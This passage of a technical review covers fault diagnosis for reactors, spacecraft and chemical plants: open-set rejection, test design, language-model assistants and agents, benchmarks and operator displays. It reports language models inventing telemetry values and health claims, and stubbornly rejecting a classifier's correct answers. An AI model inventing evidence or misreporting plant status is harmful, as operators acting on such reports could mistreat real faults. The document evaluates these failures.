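These scores measure how well a classifier chooses from a fixed list that includes the right cause, but in a real plant the cause may not be on the list. If a classifier gives three listed faults raw scores of 6, 1 and 0, the formula assigns the first a probability of 99%. If an unlisted fault produced the same raw scores, the formula would still assign the first listed fault 99%, because the percentage compares the listed faults with one another and does not measure how well any of them fits.

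Faults may also occur together. A list of 20 faults allows 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, far more than most developers will simulate. A classifier can give a separate yes or no for each fault, but one fault can change the signs of another. For example, a blockage upstream of a leak can hide it by stopping the flow that would have escaped.

Many tests also leave out faulty sensors. In *Chi-Squared Detection of Physical Accident Signatures in Nuclear Power Plant Data*, Ohemeng and Sheldon (2026) tested a simple detector on NPPAD, a public set of simulated reactor accidents with 96 variables sampled every ten seconds. The detector measures how far the readings lie from normal operation, accounting for correlations between variables. With false alarms at about 1%, it flagged 96.61% of the accident samples. When they made sensors drift by half a standard deviation, it flagged 1.5%, barely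 above its false-alarm rate. They meant the drift to represent a cyberattack, but an ageing sensor can drift in the same way.

The first of those results also suggests that NPPAD is an easy test of detection. Most of its accidents disturb the plant so much that a decades-old statistical formula is enough to detect them, and Ohemeng and Sheldon treat their result as specific to this dataset. Their false-alarm rate comes from a random split of only 302 normal samples, so it reflects very little of the variation a working plant would show in a year.

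Classifiers also lose accuracy when conditions change, even within one simulator. *Towards Universal Wasserstein Barycenters through Flow Matching* (2026) uses a version of Tennessee Eastman with 28 faults and six operating modes, which differ in product mix and production rate. A classifier with no adaptation to the mode it was tested on averaged 79% accuracy, ranging from 67% in the worst mode to 89% in the best. One adaptation method raised the average to 85% but lowered accuracy in the mode where the unadapted classifier had done best, so a buyer should ask for results in each mode.

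The step from simulator or laboratory to a working plant is probably larger, because real equipment wears and its sensors are noisy and sometimes badly calibrated. The review *Progress and challenges in the application of soft sensing technology* (2026) reports an average accuracy loss of 12.7% for nuclear pumps when laboratory data don't capture the noise on site.

Spacecraft telemetry is one of the few public sources of real data. The European Space Agency has released readings from its small OPS-SAT satellite, with each fragment labelled "normal" or "anomalous". The labels do not identify the part that failed, so researchers can use them to compare anomaly detectors but not to test whether a diagnostic tool identifies the right cause.

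### Letting a tool answer "none of these"

A diagnostic tool needs a way to report that a fault matches nothing it was trained on. The simplest way is to reject any diagnosis whose top probability is too low, but an unfamiliar fault can still get 99%. Most better methods measure distance instead. Kim and colleagues used one called OpenMax, which works as follows:

1. For each known fault, take the training examples that the network classified correctly and average their scores.
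2. Measure how far the most unusual of those examples lie from the average.
3. For a new case, calculate how extreme its distance from each known fault is, as a number w between 0 and 1.
4. Move the fraction w of each fault's score into a new category, "untrained", and recalculate the probabilities.

*Physics-Informed Graph Learning with Uncertainty Awareness for Open-Set Domain Generalization* (2026) combines two distance tests for bearing faults. The first rejects a case more than three standard deviations from the nearest known fault. The second rejects a case whose distance to the nearest fault is more than 0.3 times its distance to the second nearest, because such a case lies between the two. The 0.3 came from trials on the bearing data, so another machine would need its own value.

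Distances become misleading when the operating mode changes, because the same fault can form one cluster of readings at low production and another at high production, and the average of the two lies in the empty space between them. In *Open-Set Fault Diagnosis in Multimode Processes via Fine-Grained Deep Feature Representation*, Li, Atoui and Li (2025) therefore gave each fault a separate centre for each mode. They withheld one of three Tennessee Eastman faults at a time, in six pairs of modes, and compared their method with six standard ones.

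A third approach limits how often the tool wrongly rejects a fault it was trained to recognize. Aseeri (2026), in *Safety-Calibrated Out-of-Distribution Prediction via Contrastive Embeddings for Safety-Critical Systems*, trained a network on four families of accident in NPPAD and withheld all the others. He then scored the strangeness of 142 accidents from the four families that he had not used for training. For a 5% limit, the basic method sets the rejection threshold at the 136th smallest of these scores. If future accidents of the known kinds resemble those 142, no more than 5% of them should score above the threshold. Aseeri added a safety margin, and the tool wrongly rejected 3.8% of known accidents in the test.

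| Test | Withheld fault | Share recognised as unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Loss of coolant, or steam generator tube rupture | 100% |
| Kim and colleagues | Steam line break | 38%, 89% or 99%, depending on the network |
| Li and colleagues, six standard methods | One of three Tennessee Eastman faults | Under 50% on average |
| Li and colleagues, their own method | The same three faults | 98.7% on average |
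| Aseeri | Rod withdrawal, rod insertion, load rejection, letdown line break | About 100% each |
| Aseeri | Moderator dilution | 9% |
| Aseeri, known families changed | Steam line break | 36% |

Rejection can work, but how well depends heavily on the fault. In moderator dilution, the concentration of neutron-absorbing boron in the cooling water falls slowly, and the readings change so gradually that they stay close to those of known accidents. A steam line break was hard to recognise in two separate studies. Aseeri explains that it resembles other accidents the network knows, especially a steam generator tube rupture. A fault like that is also dangerous for an operator, because the tool's wrong answer will look plausible. An average rejection rate would hide the difficulty with both faults.

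Small design choices also matter. Kim and colleagues' three results on the steam line break came from networks that differed only in their activation function, the formula each artificial neuron applies to its input. All three networks were almost perfect on the types of accident in their training data, so a buyer could not have told from their ordinary test scores which one to avoid.

Aseeri's limit on false rejections does not cover unknown accidents that the tool fails to reject. When he set the limit at 1% with the safety margin, he needed about 222 known accidents to calculate a finite threshold. He had only 142, so the threshold became infinite and the tool rejected nothing, which met the limit but missed every unknown accident. The limit also depends on the plant behaving like the simulator, and Aseeri warns that sensor drift, ageing equipment or operators' actions could make the two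 differ.

### Testing the method on its own

Developers should test a diagnostic method on recorded or simulated faults before any operator uses it. These tests are inexpensive and developers can run them many times, but several common shortcuts make a method look better than it is.

**Test cases should be fixed first.** *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (2026), which applies language models to the Tennessee Eastman process, sets a good example by fixing thirteen scenarios in advance and using a separate set for development. In some scenarios, the right response was to leave the plant alone. A diagnostic test similarly needs cases with no fault, because a tool that always reports a fault will do well on a test made up entirely of faults.

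All the readings from one accident should go into either training or testing. Kim and colleagues' figures imply 81 simulated accidents, which they cut into 2,511 five-minute windows, each starting ten seconds after the last. They divided these windows between training and testing without keeping each accident's windows together. A test window could therefore share 290 of its 300 seconds with a training window, which makes 100% accuracy much less surprising. Li and colleagues also split the data for their known faults by sample. Aseeri split his data by run, and his networks still averaged 95% on known accidents.

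Splitting by event also shows how small a test is. Fifteen per cent of 81 accidents is 12, and a tool that diagnosed all 12 correctly could still have a true error rate of up to 22%, at 95% confidence.

**Testing a tool on novel faults requires withholding whole types of fault.** Leaving out a few examples of each type only tests whether the tool recognises new cases of familiar faults. Developers have to remove every example of one type from both training and tuning, then repeat the test with a different type each time. Kim and colleagues reported the rejection setting that gave the best average accuracy. That average included accuracy on the withheld accident, and nobody could choose a setting that way for a fault that has never happened. The researchers suggest choosing the setting by treating a known accident as unknown. A fair test would then use a second withheld accident to measure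 the result.

Testers should blank each sensor in turn, freeze it at its last value, and make it drift, then do the same to every group of sensors that shares a power supply or data unit. For each case, they should record whether the tool keeps the right diagnosis, reports that it cannot identify the cause, or switches to a wrong diagnosis with high confidence. The last outcome is the most dangerous, but a single accuracy figure counts it the same as a report that the cause cannot be identified.

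Tests should include combinations of faults. Engineers can't test every pair, but they can choose pairs of faults that are most likely to occur together or hide each other. A tool that names one of the two faults and reports that something remains unexplained has given a useful partial diagnosis.

Besides accuracy, testers should report the *detection delay*, which is the time from the start of a fault to the first alarm, and the time to a correct diagnosis that stays correct. They can then compare both with the time margin. Ohemeng and Sheldon cite a network by Ateya and Salman that classified 97.1% of simulated reactor accidents correctly within 100 seconds and 99.88% by the end. The earlier figure is more useful to an operator who has to act within two minutes. Rejection also takes time. Aseeri's tool typically needed about 290 seconds to flag an unknown accident because it first had to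 collect a full window of readings.

*Top-k accuracy* is the share of cases in which the right cause is among the tool's first k suggestions. It suits a tool that gives operators a shortlist. The figure means little unless the reader knows how many possible causes there were, since picking three out of four at random would include the right one 75% of the time.

*Calibration* describes whether a tool's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If it gives 100 diagnoses with 90% confidence, about 90 should be correct. Testers calculate the *expected calibration error* by grouping diagnoses by confidence, finding the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaging the gaps, weighted by group size. In *A process-guided uncertainty-aware deep learning framework*, accounting for each sensor's reliability reduced this error from 0.040 to 0.037. Both values are low,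 and the difference is too small for an operator to notice. Calibration on known faults also does not carry over to novel ones. A classifier that labels an unlisted fault as a listed one with 99% confidence is wrong every time, however well calibrated it was in the test.

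## Language models as diagnostic assistants

A large language model is a neural network trained on text to predict what comes next. It can read a manual, a maintenance log and an operator's question together, which the methods in the previous section can't do. But it has no built-in model of the plant, and it receives only the readings that other software puts in its prompt. How far an operator can rely on it depends largely on whether its job is to find documents, explain another program's diagnosis or investigate the fault itself.

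### Finding procedures and past events

An operator facing an unfamiliar alarm may need one paragraph out of thousands of pages. In *retrieval-augmented generation*, software splits manuals, procedures and incident reports into passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It converts the operator's question the same way, finds the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's, and puts those passages in the language model's prompt. The model then uses them to write an answer.

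Without retrieval, a language model can use only what it learned in training. *Towards a Reliable Offline Personal AI Assistant for Long Duration Spaceflight* (Bensch, Bensch and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an astronaut on a spacewalk who asks how to fix a component that the training data did not cover. The model may invent plausible steps, perhaps with the wrong tool, and word them as confidently as real ones.

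Retrieval reduces that risk but introduces other errors. The embeddings used for search represent topics better than quantities, so a search may confuse a passage about a 60 °C limit with one about a 90 °C limit. The search also covers only indexed documents, not live readings, and it may find one procedure but miss another that it refers to.

An outdated procedure can be as dangerous as an invented one. *Proposal of an AI-Based Support Assistant for the ALICE-FIT Detector Setup* (Mermer, Muszyński et al., 2025) describes a planned assistant for operators of a particle detector at CERN. Experts would set how long each document is valid and retire or mark old versions, and every answer would show the version and date of its sources. The assistant is still a design, with no results so far.

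In *Empowering All-in-Loop Health Management of Spacecraft Power System in the Mega-Constellation Era*, Di, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether the references given by their assistant, SpaceHMchat, led to real documents. Of 965 references, 939 did. They attribute the other 26 to source labels that the model dropped while writing. The count does not show whether each document supported the claim that cited it, so an operator would still have to open the document before acting on the claim.

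### Explaining another program's diagnosis

In this second use, a conventional program finds the fault and the language model puts the result into words. *Integrating LLMs for Explainable Fault Diagnosis in Complex Systems* (Dave, Nguyen and Vilim, 2024) connects OpenAI's GPT-4 to PRO-AID, the physics-based Argonne program described earlier. GPT-4 receives PRO-AID's diagnosis, along with a list of sensors, possible faults and the links between them, and answers the operator's questions.

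In a test at Argonne's liquid-sodium facility, staff added 10 °C to the output of one temperature sensor. About a minute later, several residuals became active in a pattern that only a fault in that sensor would produce. GPT-4 reported the fault correctly, listed the sensors behind each residual and explained why PRO-AID had ruled out the other faults.

With this arrangement the language model can't change the diagnosis, but it can still explain it badly. When Dave and colleagues asked about a healthy sensor, GPT-4 described a rising average and increasingly inconsistent readings, then concluded that the sensor was working normally. The conclusion was right, but the reasons suggested a fault, and an operator who trusted them might have checked a working instrument. A newer model would probably write a better answer. The demonstration covered only one fault, so it doesn't show how often explanations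 go wrong.

Answering an operator's question can also require the model to do more than explain. *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025) describes software that adds live readings to each question an operator types. One sample question is whether it is safe to increase reactor power. Unless a conventional program has already calculated the safety margin, the language model has to make that judgement itself. *Complex System Diagnostics Using a Knowledge Graph-Informed and Large Language Model-Enhanced Framework* (2025) describes a partial remedy in which the model classifies each question and sends some kinds to a diagnostic tool. The model chose tools reliably across 60 questions, but choosing the right tool is much easier than diagnosing a fault.

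### Investigating the fault as an agent

An *agent* is a language model running in a loop. It reads the evidence so far and chooses a next step, such as a database query, a calculation or a question to the operator. Ordinary software carries out the step and returns the result, and the loop continues until the model names a cause. Because the model chooses what to examine and interprets the results, it can miss the decisive reading, fail to account for what it has ruled out, or stop too early. If its tools can change the plant, it can also make the fault worse while investigating.

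One way to limit these errors is to set the rules of the investigation in advance. *Agentic4PDM* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) uses agents to compare each signal from a bearing or motor with labelled examples of every candidate fault, identify the distinctions they can't yet make and propose further measurements. Another agent proposes the diagnosis, and an ordinary program checks that all the agents followed the rules. The program can confirm that they considered every listed fault, but not that they interpreted the signals correctly. The team reports that the system outperformed the methods they compared it with, including on data from a customer.

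### The NASA Ames prototype

Lopez-Francos and colleagues leave much less to the language model. In their prototype, built around the false ammonia alarm of 2015, the model talks to the crew and passes requests between programs. Ordinary software keeps the record of the incident, ranks the causes, checks requests and carries out any action that matters. The models run on a local computer. The demonstration went as follows:

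1. Simulated telemetry triggered the alarm. A diagnostic program ranked three possible causes (a real leak, an instrument error and a harmless thermal disturbance), and a program called the state manager stored the ranking.
2. Through a small talking robot, the language model alerted the crew, confirmed that they were isolated from the module and asked about irritation, haze, droplets or odd equipment behaviour. The system stored the crew's own words alongside a structured version. The diagnostic program updated the ranking but kept the leak on the list.
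3. The diagnostic program identified an observation near the heat exchanger as the most useful next check. A separate program refused to let a person go in, so the language model requested a robot inspection.
4. A mobile robot travelled to a mock heat exchanger, took a photograph and returned a simulated reading that showed no ammonia. A vision model described the photograph, but the photograph itself remained the primary evidence.
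5. The diagnostic program moved instrument error to the top. The language model explained the change to the crew, and the module stayed isolated.
6. Another program retrieved the procedure for resetting the instrument. Once the crew approved, ordinary software reset a mock unit, the false signal cleared and a separate input reported no ammonia. The decision to return to normal stayed with the crew.

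Lopez-Francos and colleagues distinguish *epistemic actions*, which gather information, from *operational actions*, which change the vehicle or commit the crew to a response with serious consequences. The language model can choose epistemic actions from a fixed list, and each robot task specifies the target, the permitted sensors and when to stop. Operational actions need the crew's approval, except for safing, which can proceed without waiting for the language model.

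Some actions test a diagnosis and also change the vehicle. Resetting the data unit did both, so the prototype treats it as operational. Treating all such tests this way is safer, because opening a valve just to see what happens can turn a small fault into a large one.

The state manager also records three cases separately: the robot found no ammonia, the robot failed to take a reading, or nobody has checked yet. These are easy to confuse in a chat history, but only the first is evidence against a leak.

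The language model can still misrecord what the crew says. If it recorded "we saw no haze" as a sighting of haze, the diagnostic program would rank causes using false evidence. To catch such mistakes, the design has the model read the report back to the crew. The diagnostic program would also miss any cause that is not on its list, even if the language model recorded everything correctly.

The evidence so far is one complete run, which showed only that the parts work together. Lopez-Francos and colleagues have not yet measured any effect on diagnosis or human performance. Nor have they tested the system with missing, delayed or conflicting evidence, although conflicting evidence was a major reason the real alarm was difficult.

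### Where other systems draw the line

SpaceHMchat and NuHF-Claw, a support system for nuclear control rooms, divide the work differently from the NASA and Argonne systems.

| System | Language model's work | Other software's work | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA Ames prototype | Talks to the crew, requests checks, explains | Ranks causes, keeps the record, executes actions | One run of the ammonia scenario |
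| Argonne's PRO-AID with GPT-4 | Explains the diagnosis | Diagnoses from physical equations | One false sensor reading in a sodium loop |
| SpaceHMchat | Identifies the operating mode and the fault, runs detection tools, searches documents | Detects anomalies | A ground rig that reproduces a spacecraft power system, with 17 fault types |
| NuHF-Claw | Estimates the risk of operator error, writes a simulation of the operator | Identifies the event, combines the risks | A reactor simulator, with three graduate students |

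SpaceHMchat gives the language model the most responsibility. The model identifies the operating mode, such as charging in sunlight, by following a decision tree written by engineers. It got all 50 test cases right, including each of the 350 steps. Di and colleagues also trained a model on labelled sensor data to name the fault directly, which was 89.43% accurate on more than 85,000 samples. That is good enough for a shortlist, but about one diagnosis in ten was wrong. The trained model chooses from a fixed list of faults, as an ordinary classifier does.

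*NuHF-Claw* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) uses a conventional neural network to identify what has happened in the plant. Language models estimate how likely the operator is to make a mistake and write code that simulates the operator's perception, memory and movements. If the combined risk is too high, the system may only make suggestions, which the operator must approve.

The researchers recruited three students, though their discussion refers to six participants, and compared the simulated operator's times with recorded mouse movements. They did not compare people working with and without the tool, so the test can't show that the tool prevents errors. The tool's risk analysis can take up to 150 seconds, which could use up the whole time margin in a fast event.

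### Benchmarks on industrial equipment

Suppliers may offer a language model as a layer on top of a working diagnostic program. *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools* (Kim, 2026) tested whether that layer helps, using 150 runs of the Tennessee Eastman chemical plant simulation. Each run was either normal or had one of five faults. Seven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, diagnosed each run first from a numerical summary alone, then again with a simple statistical classifier's answer added to the prompt.

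| Source of the diagnosis | Correct, averaged over the seven models |
|---|---|
| Language model alone | 64.7% |
| Language model with the classifier's answer | 77.4% |
| Classifier alone | 83.3% |
| Always picking the right source when either is right | 92.8% |

Adding the language model to the classifier made diagnosis 5.9 percentage points worse than using the classifier alone (95% interval 0.7 to 12.0). The combined system still did nearly 13 points better than the language model alone, and a supplier who made only that comparison could truthfully advertise the gain. Buyers should therefore ask for a comparison with the classifier alone.

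The language models failed mostly by rejecting the classifier's correct answers. The final answer was wrong in 140 of the 295 cases where only the classifier was right, and in 15 of the 99 where only the language model was initially right. Claude Sonnet 5 accepted 97% of the classifier's correct answers but kept only 25% of its own correct answers when the classifier was wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 kept all of its own correct answers and accepted none of the classifier's corrections. Kim deliberately chose a classifier that made enough mistakes to study, so the size of the gap between the two kinds of failure may differ elsewhere.

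*Can LLM Agents Efficiently Identify Appliance Faults?* (McCabe, Lukens and Huang, 2026) tested agents on a simulated espresso machine with nine possible faults. An agent sees eight sensor readings and guesses the fault. If it is wrong, it chooses an action and another sensor reading before guessing again, for up to ten turns. The best of twelve models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right on the first guess in 61.1% of games. The twelve did not include the strongest models of late 2026, but newer models were not always better. Claude Sonnet 5 needed an average of 2.26 turns, while the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 needed 1.74. Real faults are harder to diagnose in one respect, because nobody tells an operator immediately whether a guess is right.

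Three small open models were right on their first guess 13% to 15% of the time, little better than chance, and often ran out of turns. When ordinary software listed the faults already tried and those remaining, they ran out of turns in fewer than 8% of games. This supports the NASA team's decision to keep the state of the investigation outside the language model.

### Benchmarks on cloud failures

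Many more agent tests use cloud services, the networks of small programs behind websites and apps. These services are only a proxy for physical plants, because their logs often contain written descriptions of a failure and engineers can inject and repeat faults cheaply and safely. A reactor or chemical plant produces mostly numerical data and allows few experiments.

*Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) compares methods on 90 failures from eight public datasets. The score is the share of cases in which a method's first answer is the right service, machine or other component, and failing to answer counts as wrong. Three simple set-ups leave the model free to investigate: a single prompt containing the evidence, an agent that writes database queries, and OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which writes its own analysis programs. The paper compares these with published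 agents whose designers had scripted part of the investigation.

| Method | First answer correct |
|---|---|
| Simple set-ups with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GPT-6.1 Sol or GPT-6 Astra | 74–87% |
| Simple set-ups with GPT-6 Luna or Claude Haiku 5.5 | 60–71% |
| Published scripted agents, averaged over Luna, Haiku and Flash | 16–53% |
| Statistical and causal methods without a language model | 6–39% |
| Random ranking | 5.5% |

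An agent that follows a script can miss evidence it needs for a diagnosis. In one failure, a shopping-cart service's refused connections to the inventory service rose from 43 to 609, while its successful stock checks fell from 3,205 to zero. GPT-6 Luna named the inventory service as the cause from a single prompt containing those log lines. One of the scripted agents would not see the logs unless its selected procedure included a step for reading them.

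In Kim's study, a simple classifier beat the language models, but it had trained on labelled faults from the same simulated plant. Bi and colleagues left out methods that need such training, which may explain why their results seem to contradict his. Language models may therefore be most useful where labelled faults are scarce, as they often are in safety-critical plants. The cloud cases were also easier to diagnose than many real incidents, because the team excluded those with several faults or no visible evidence and gave every method the period in which the failure occurred.

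Letting a model investigate freely has an advantage, but that is not a reason to let it act freely as well. Codex, for example, could read the data but was instructed not to modify it. For a design like NASA's, the cloud results suggest permitting as many information-gathering actions as safety allows, since a short list could exclude the decisive check.

### Typical failures and what reduces them

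In tests of SpaceHMchat, Di and colleagues asked an ordinary language model about the spacecraft's condition without the instructions and data that their system supplies. The model's answer included invented evidence. It gave a solar-array voltage of 29.42 V, when the telemetry for that period showed about 28.75 V, and described attitude control and communications as healthy. The same question produced a correct answer when software supplied the readings and a decision tree. Displays should take numbers directly from the plant's data and use the model only for the surrounding text.

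An incorrect causal explanation is harder to spot when every reading it cites is real. McCabe and colleagues had a second language model rate the agents' explanations, and those that accompanied correct guesses scored over 24% higher on average. Letting agents revise their guesses in response to the rating improved first guesses for two of the three small open models. However, a wrong diagnosis can still come with a convincing explanation.

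Giving a model relevant physics seems to make it less likely to follow bad advice. In Kim's bearing tests, incorrect advice sometimes made a model abandon a correct diagnosis. This happened about 25 percentage points less often, on average, when the prompt included the vibration frequencies that each kind of damage should produce. Regrouping the chemical plant's readings by subsystem, which added no new information, had no clear benefit.

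Language models can also give different answers to the same data, even when their randomness setting is zero. Kim therefore sent each prompt twice to separate the effect of advice from ordinary variation. Variation across repeated answers can also be a warning sign. McCabe and colleagues measured how much a model's first guesses varied, using the entropy formula from the previous section. When the guesses varied a lot, about 21% of games ended without a correct diagnosis, compared with about 3% when they mostly agreed. Agreement is only limited evidence that a diagnosis is correct, because a model can repeat the same mistake.

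Small changes in prompt wording can affect which kind of error the models make. Kim told them to weigh both sources without automatically deferring to either, and then also showed them their own earlier diagnosis.

| Prompt | Correct | Ignored a correct classifier | Gave up a correct diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 77.4% | 140 of 295 | 15 of 99 |
| Told to weigh both sources | 76.1% | 161 of 295 | 6 of 99 |
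| Also shown its earlier diagnosis | 72.2% | 215 of 295 | 0 of 99 |

The last row matters for chat tools, which normally keep earlier answers in the conversation. Once a model has named a cause, it may keep giving that answer even when better evidence arrives. Starting a new conversation for a second opinion might avoid this, but Kim did not test it. Engineers should repeat the diagnostic tests whenever they change the prompt or the model.

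Delay rules out some uses. SpaceHMchat took 49 seconds to identify a fault and more than two minutes for each search for causes, risks or repairs. That may be acceptable for a satellite in a stable orbit but would be far too slow for an aircraft near the ground. The CERN team aims to deliver 95% of answers within a few seconds.

Longer reasoning does not reliably improve accuracy enough to justify the wait. In the cloud tests, it changed accuracy by a few points at most and took up to seven times as long. In a follow-up with four of Kim's models, more reasoning raised accuracy by 5.2 points when the models worked unaided, but by only 2.2 points when they also had the classifier's answer, a gain that could have been due to chance. An operator short of time would probably lose little by using the faster setting.

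## Presenting a diagnosis so that the operator can judge it

How a diagnosis is displayed affects whether the operator acts on it, checks it or rejects it. The same calculation could appear as "instrument error", as "instrument error, 82%", or as three ranked causes with the readings that support each. The ranked list gives the operator the most to check but takes the longest to read.

Designers must decide how many possible causes to show, how to express confidence and whether to give reasons. They must also decide whether to show the details at once or on request, and whether the operator sees the tool's answer before forming a view.

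### One cause or several

A single diagnosis is quick to read and leads straight to one procedure. It suits events that leave the operator little time to spare and faults that the tool rarely misdiagnoses.

Listing several possible causes shows the operator what else could explain the readings. A display that shows only the most probable cause could leave out a less likely but deadly one, such as the leak in the ammonia example. The list is more useful if it ranks causes by probability, marks the dangerous ones and gives the check that would rule each of them out. It also needs a "none of these" entry, or the operator may be left choosing between wrong answers.

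A longer list of possible causes can also make the operator's diagnosis less accurate. Suppose a tool's first answer is right 80% of the time, and the right cause is among its first three answers 95% of the time. To do as well as an operator who always follows the first answer, an operator who chooses from the three must pick correctly in about 84% of the cases where the right cause is listed (0.80 / 0.95). The longer list therefore helps only if the operator can tell the candidates apart, using either the display or their own knowledge.

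### Confidence in words or numbers

Words such as "likely" are easy to understand, but one person may read "likely" as 60% and another as 90%. Numerical probabilities let an operator compare possible diagnoses and see each one gain or lose support as readings arrive, though they can look more precise than the calculation justifies.

Developers should display a percentage only if they have checked its calibration on realistic cases. Otherwise, it would be more honest to use a few words with published meanings, such as "likely" for diagnoses that were right in 70% to 90% of tests. Either way, the operator needs a separate warning when the readings do not resemble any known fault.

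### Reasons, and what they can hide

An operator can check a diagnosis more easily if the tool gives its reasons. For example, if the tool reports a coolant leak because pressure is falling and radiation in the containment building is rising, the operator can check both readings. A tool built on physical equations can list the mass or energy balances that the readings violate. A neural network doesn't produce such a list, so developers often calculate *contribution scores*, which estimate how much each reading influenced the output.

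One common method, SHAP, adds the readings one at a time in every possible order and averages the change that each one makes. Suppose a model gives a coolant leak a probability of 20% without either reading, 50% with pressure alone, 40% with radiation alone and 90% with both. Pressure adds 30 points if it comes first and 50 if it comes second, so its score is 40. Radiation adds 20 points if it comes first and 40 if it comes second, so its score is 30. The two scores add up to the full 70-point rise from 20% to 90%.

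These scores describe the model's calculation, which may differ from what happened in the plant. If a pump fails, the low flow downstream could get the highest score even though it is a symptom of the failure. Li and Groth warn in *Toward Trustworthy Diagnostic Reasoning for AI-Based Fault Diagnosis in Safety-Critical Systems* that a model may detect an abnormal condition but fail to separate root causes from symptoms.

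The scores can also be wrong about which readings matter. *Evaluating the Reliability of Explainable Machine Learning for Spacecraft Actuator Fault Detection* tested SHAP and a similar method, LIME, on simulated thruster and reaction-wheel faults whose location was known. Both identified the right readings for severe faults but did worse when faults were subtle or the underlying classifier was poor, which is when an operator most needs an explanation.

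Trained professionals do not always benefit from more explanation either. In *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians’ Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy* (2024), 28 clinicians received different levels of explanation for an AI system's breast cancer diagnoses. More explanation did not consistently improve their trust or their accuracy. Medical images are very different from reactor alarms, but clinicians, like operators, know their field and have to judge a machine's answer.

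### Always visible or on request, before or after

Hiding details until the operator asks for them keeps the screen clear, but the operator may not ask. In *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, experts who worked with a decision-making program said its explanations were useful but rarely opened them, mainly because they were short of time. When they did, it was usually because the program's decision differed from their own initial one. An operator who makes the same mistake as the tool would see no difference, and so may leave the details unread.

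Showing operators the AI's advice before they make their own assessment saves time and can direct their attention to the right system, but it can also stop them from considering other causes. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* describes an experiment, published in August 2026, in which people relied on the AI more if they saw its explanation before making their own assessment. Clinicians did best with the prediction alone. The findings suggest asking users to commit to an initial hypothesis before they see the AI's output.

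In a control room, that rule may add little delay when the tool is slow. Some of the diagnostic tools described earlier need a minute or more of readings or processing before they produce an answer, and an operator could use that time to note a first impression. For a tool that answers within a second, the designer would have to weigh the added delay against the time margin.

### A worked design for a reactor control room

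Cho and Lee combine several of these choices in one screen for a nuclear plant. When their software detects an abnormal condition, a button lights up on the operator's normal display, and pressing it opens the diagnosis. Each item on the screen addresses a particular error.

| Item | What the operator sees | Error it should prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and candidates | Top result in a yellow panel; alternatives with confidence levels after a click | Confusing the cause of the event |
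| Contributing systems and variables | A plant diagram, coloured by each system's influence on the diagnosis | Confusing the cause of the event |
| Procedure entry conditions | A true/false table, with current values and setpoints after a click | Missing a critical alarm among many |
| Sensor validity | A grey entry that appears only if a sensor is faulty | Misjudging a false reading |
| Time margin | Colour-coded time left before the reactor shuts down automatically | Misjudging the time available and responding late |

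The layout shows the result first, then its urgency, the likely cause, and the evidence for and against that cause. One shared panel shows live values and trends for the item the operator selects, so the operator doesn't have to switch screens. A separate button opens the matching procedure, but the software does not operate any equipment.

The entry conditions are probably the most valuable item. They compare plant readings with written limits, so operators can use them to check the neural network's diagnosis in terms they already know. If the tool names a procedure with four entry conditions and only one is true, the diagnosis could be wrong or the fault could be at an early stage, and the trends would help the operator decide which. But the table is not an independent check if the same broken sensor feeds both it and the diagnostic model, so the display should show sensor validity beside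 the table.

Cho and Lee want operators to compare several plausible causes, but parts of the design could undermine this aim. The screen opens with one cause and hides the alternatives until the operator selects that cause. Under time pressure, many operators may never look at them. When an operator does choose another candidate, the module switches to it, which makes it harder to compare the evidence for two causes side by side. Showing the top three causes from the start would take up little space.

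If the sensor panel lists only the faulty sensors that the software finds, an empty panel could mean that every sensor passed or that the check did not run. The NASA Ames prototype avoids a similar confusion by recording "found nothing" and "not checked" separately. Showing the number of sensors checked and the time of the last check would avoid it here.

Designers also need to choose colours carefully. Red on the plant diagram marks the systems that contributed most to the diagnosis, but operators who associate red with danger could think those systems have failed.

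Cho and Lee claim that the interface they built reduces mental effort and supports faster, more accurate judgement, but they have not yet tested it with operators. They plan to connect it to a plant simulator and measure situation awareness, response time and diagnostic accuracy.

### Daphne, an assistant for spacecraft life support

Researchers at Texas A&M University have tested explanations with people. Their assistant, Daphne-AT, helps astronauts deal with faults in a spacecraft's life-support system, which maintains the air and water. On a long mission, the crew could not wait for an answer from Earth. Daphne detects anomalies in the telemetry, proposes causes, recommends actions and answers questions. *Virtual Assistant for Anomaly Resolution in Long Duration Exploration Missions* (2021) describes an early prototype that did all of this with fairly simple algorithms and explanations.

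*Virtual Assistants for Anomaly Treatment* (Dutta, Josan and colleagues, 2022) describes tests of Daphne in HERA, a NASA habitat where crews live through simulated space missions. Speech recognition was much worse there than in the laboratory, probably because of echoes, and the team had to add a list of words that sound alike, such as "two", "to" and "too". Early tests also showed that crews needed to talk to Daphne while their hands were busy, and that it needed a wake word. The researchers eventually dropped the natural-language interface for that series of missions.

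This version of Daphne also could not use the crew's observations. If the telemetry fitted both a clogged filter and a bad sensor, an astronaut who inspected the filter had no way to enter the result. Dutta and colleagues planned a version that would prompt the crew to make such an inspection, combine the result with the telemetry and update the diagnosis. Operators could then use the display to help investigate the fault, and would have less need to judge a finished diagnosis by its wording.

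### Accuracy changed performance but not trust

*Effects of Explanations and Accuracy on Human Performance and Trust* (Dutta, Josan and colleagues, 2025) divided 30 people into three groups, which used a highly accurate, moderately accurate or inaccurate version of Daphne. Everyone completed two sessions, one with explanations and one without. The researchers counted correct diagnoses, recorded the time each took, and used questionnaires to measure trust, workload, situation awareness and participants' confidence in their own answers.

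| Measure | Effect of adding explanations | Effect of the tool's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic performance | Higher | Significant |
| Trust in the tool | Higher | Not significant |
| Situation awareness | Higher | Not significant |
| Confidence in own answer | Higher | Significant |
| Workload | No benefit listed | Significant |

The abstract gives no effect sizes, so the table cannot show whether explanations prevented one wrong diagnosis per session or several. The abstract also describes the participants only as "individuals", and trained crews could respond differently.

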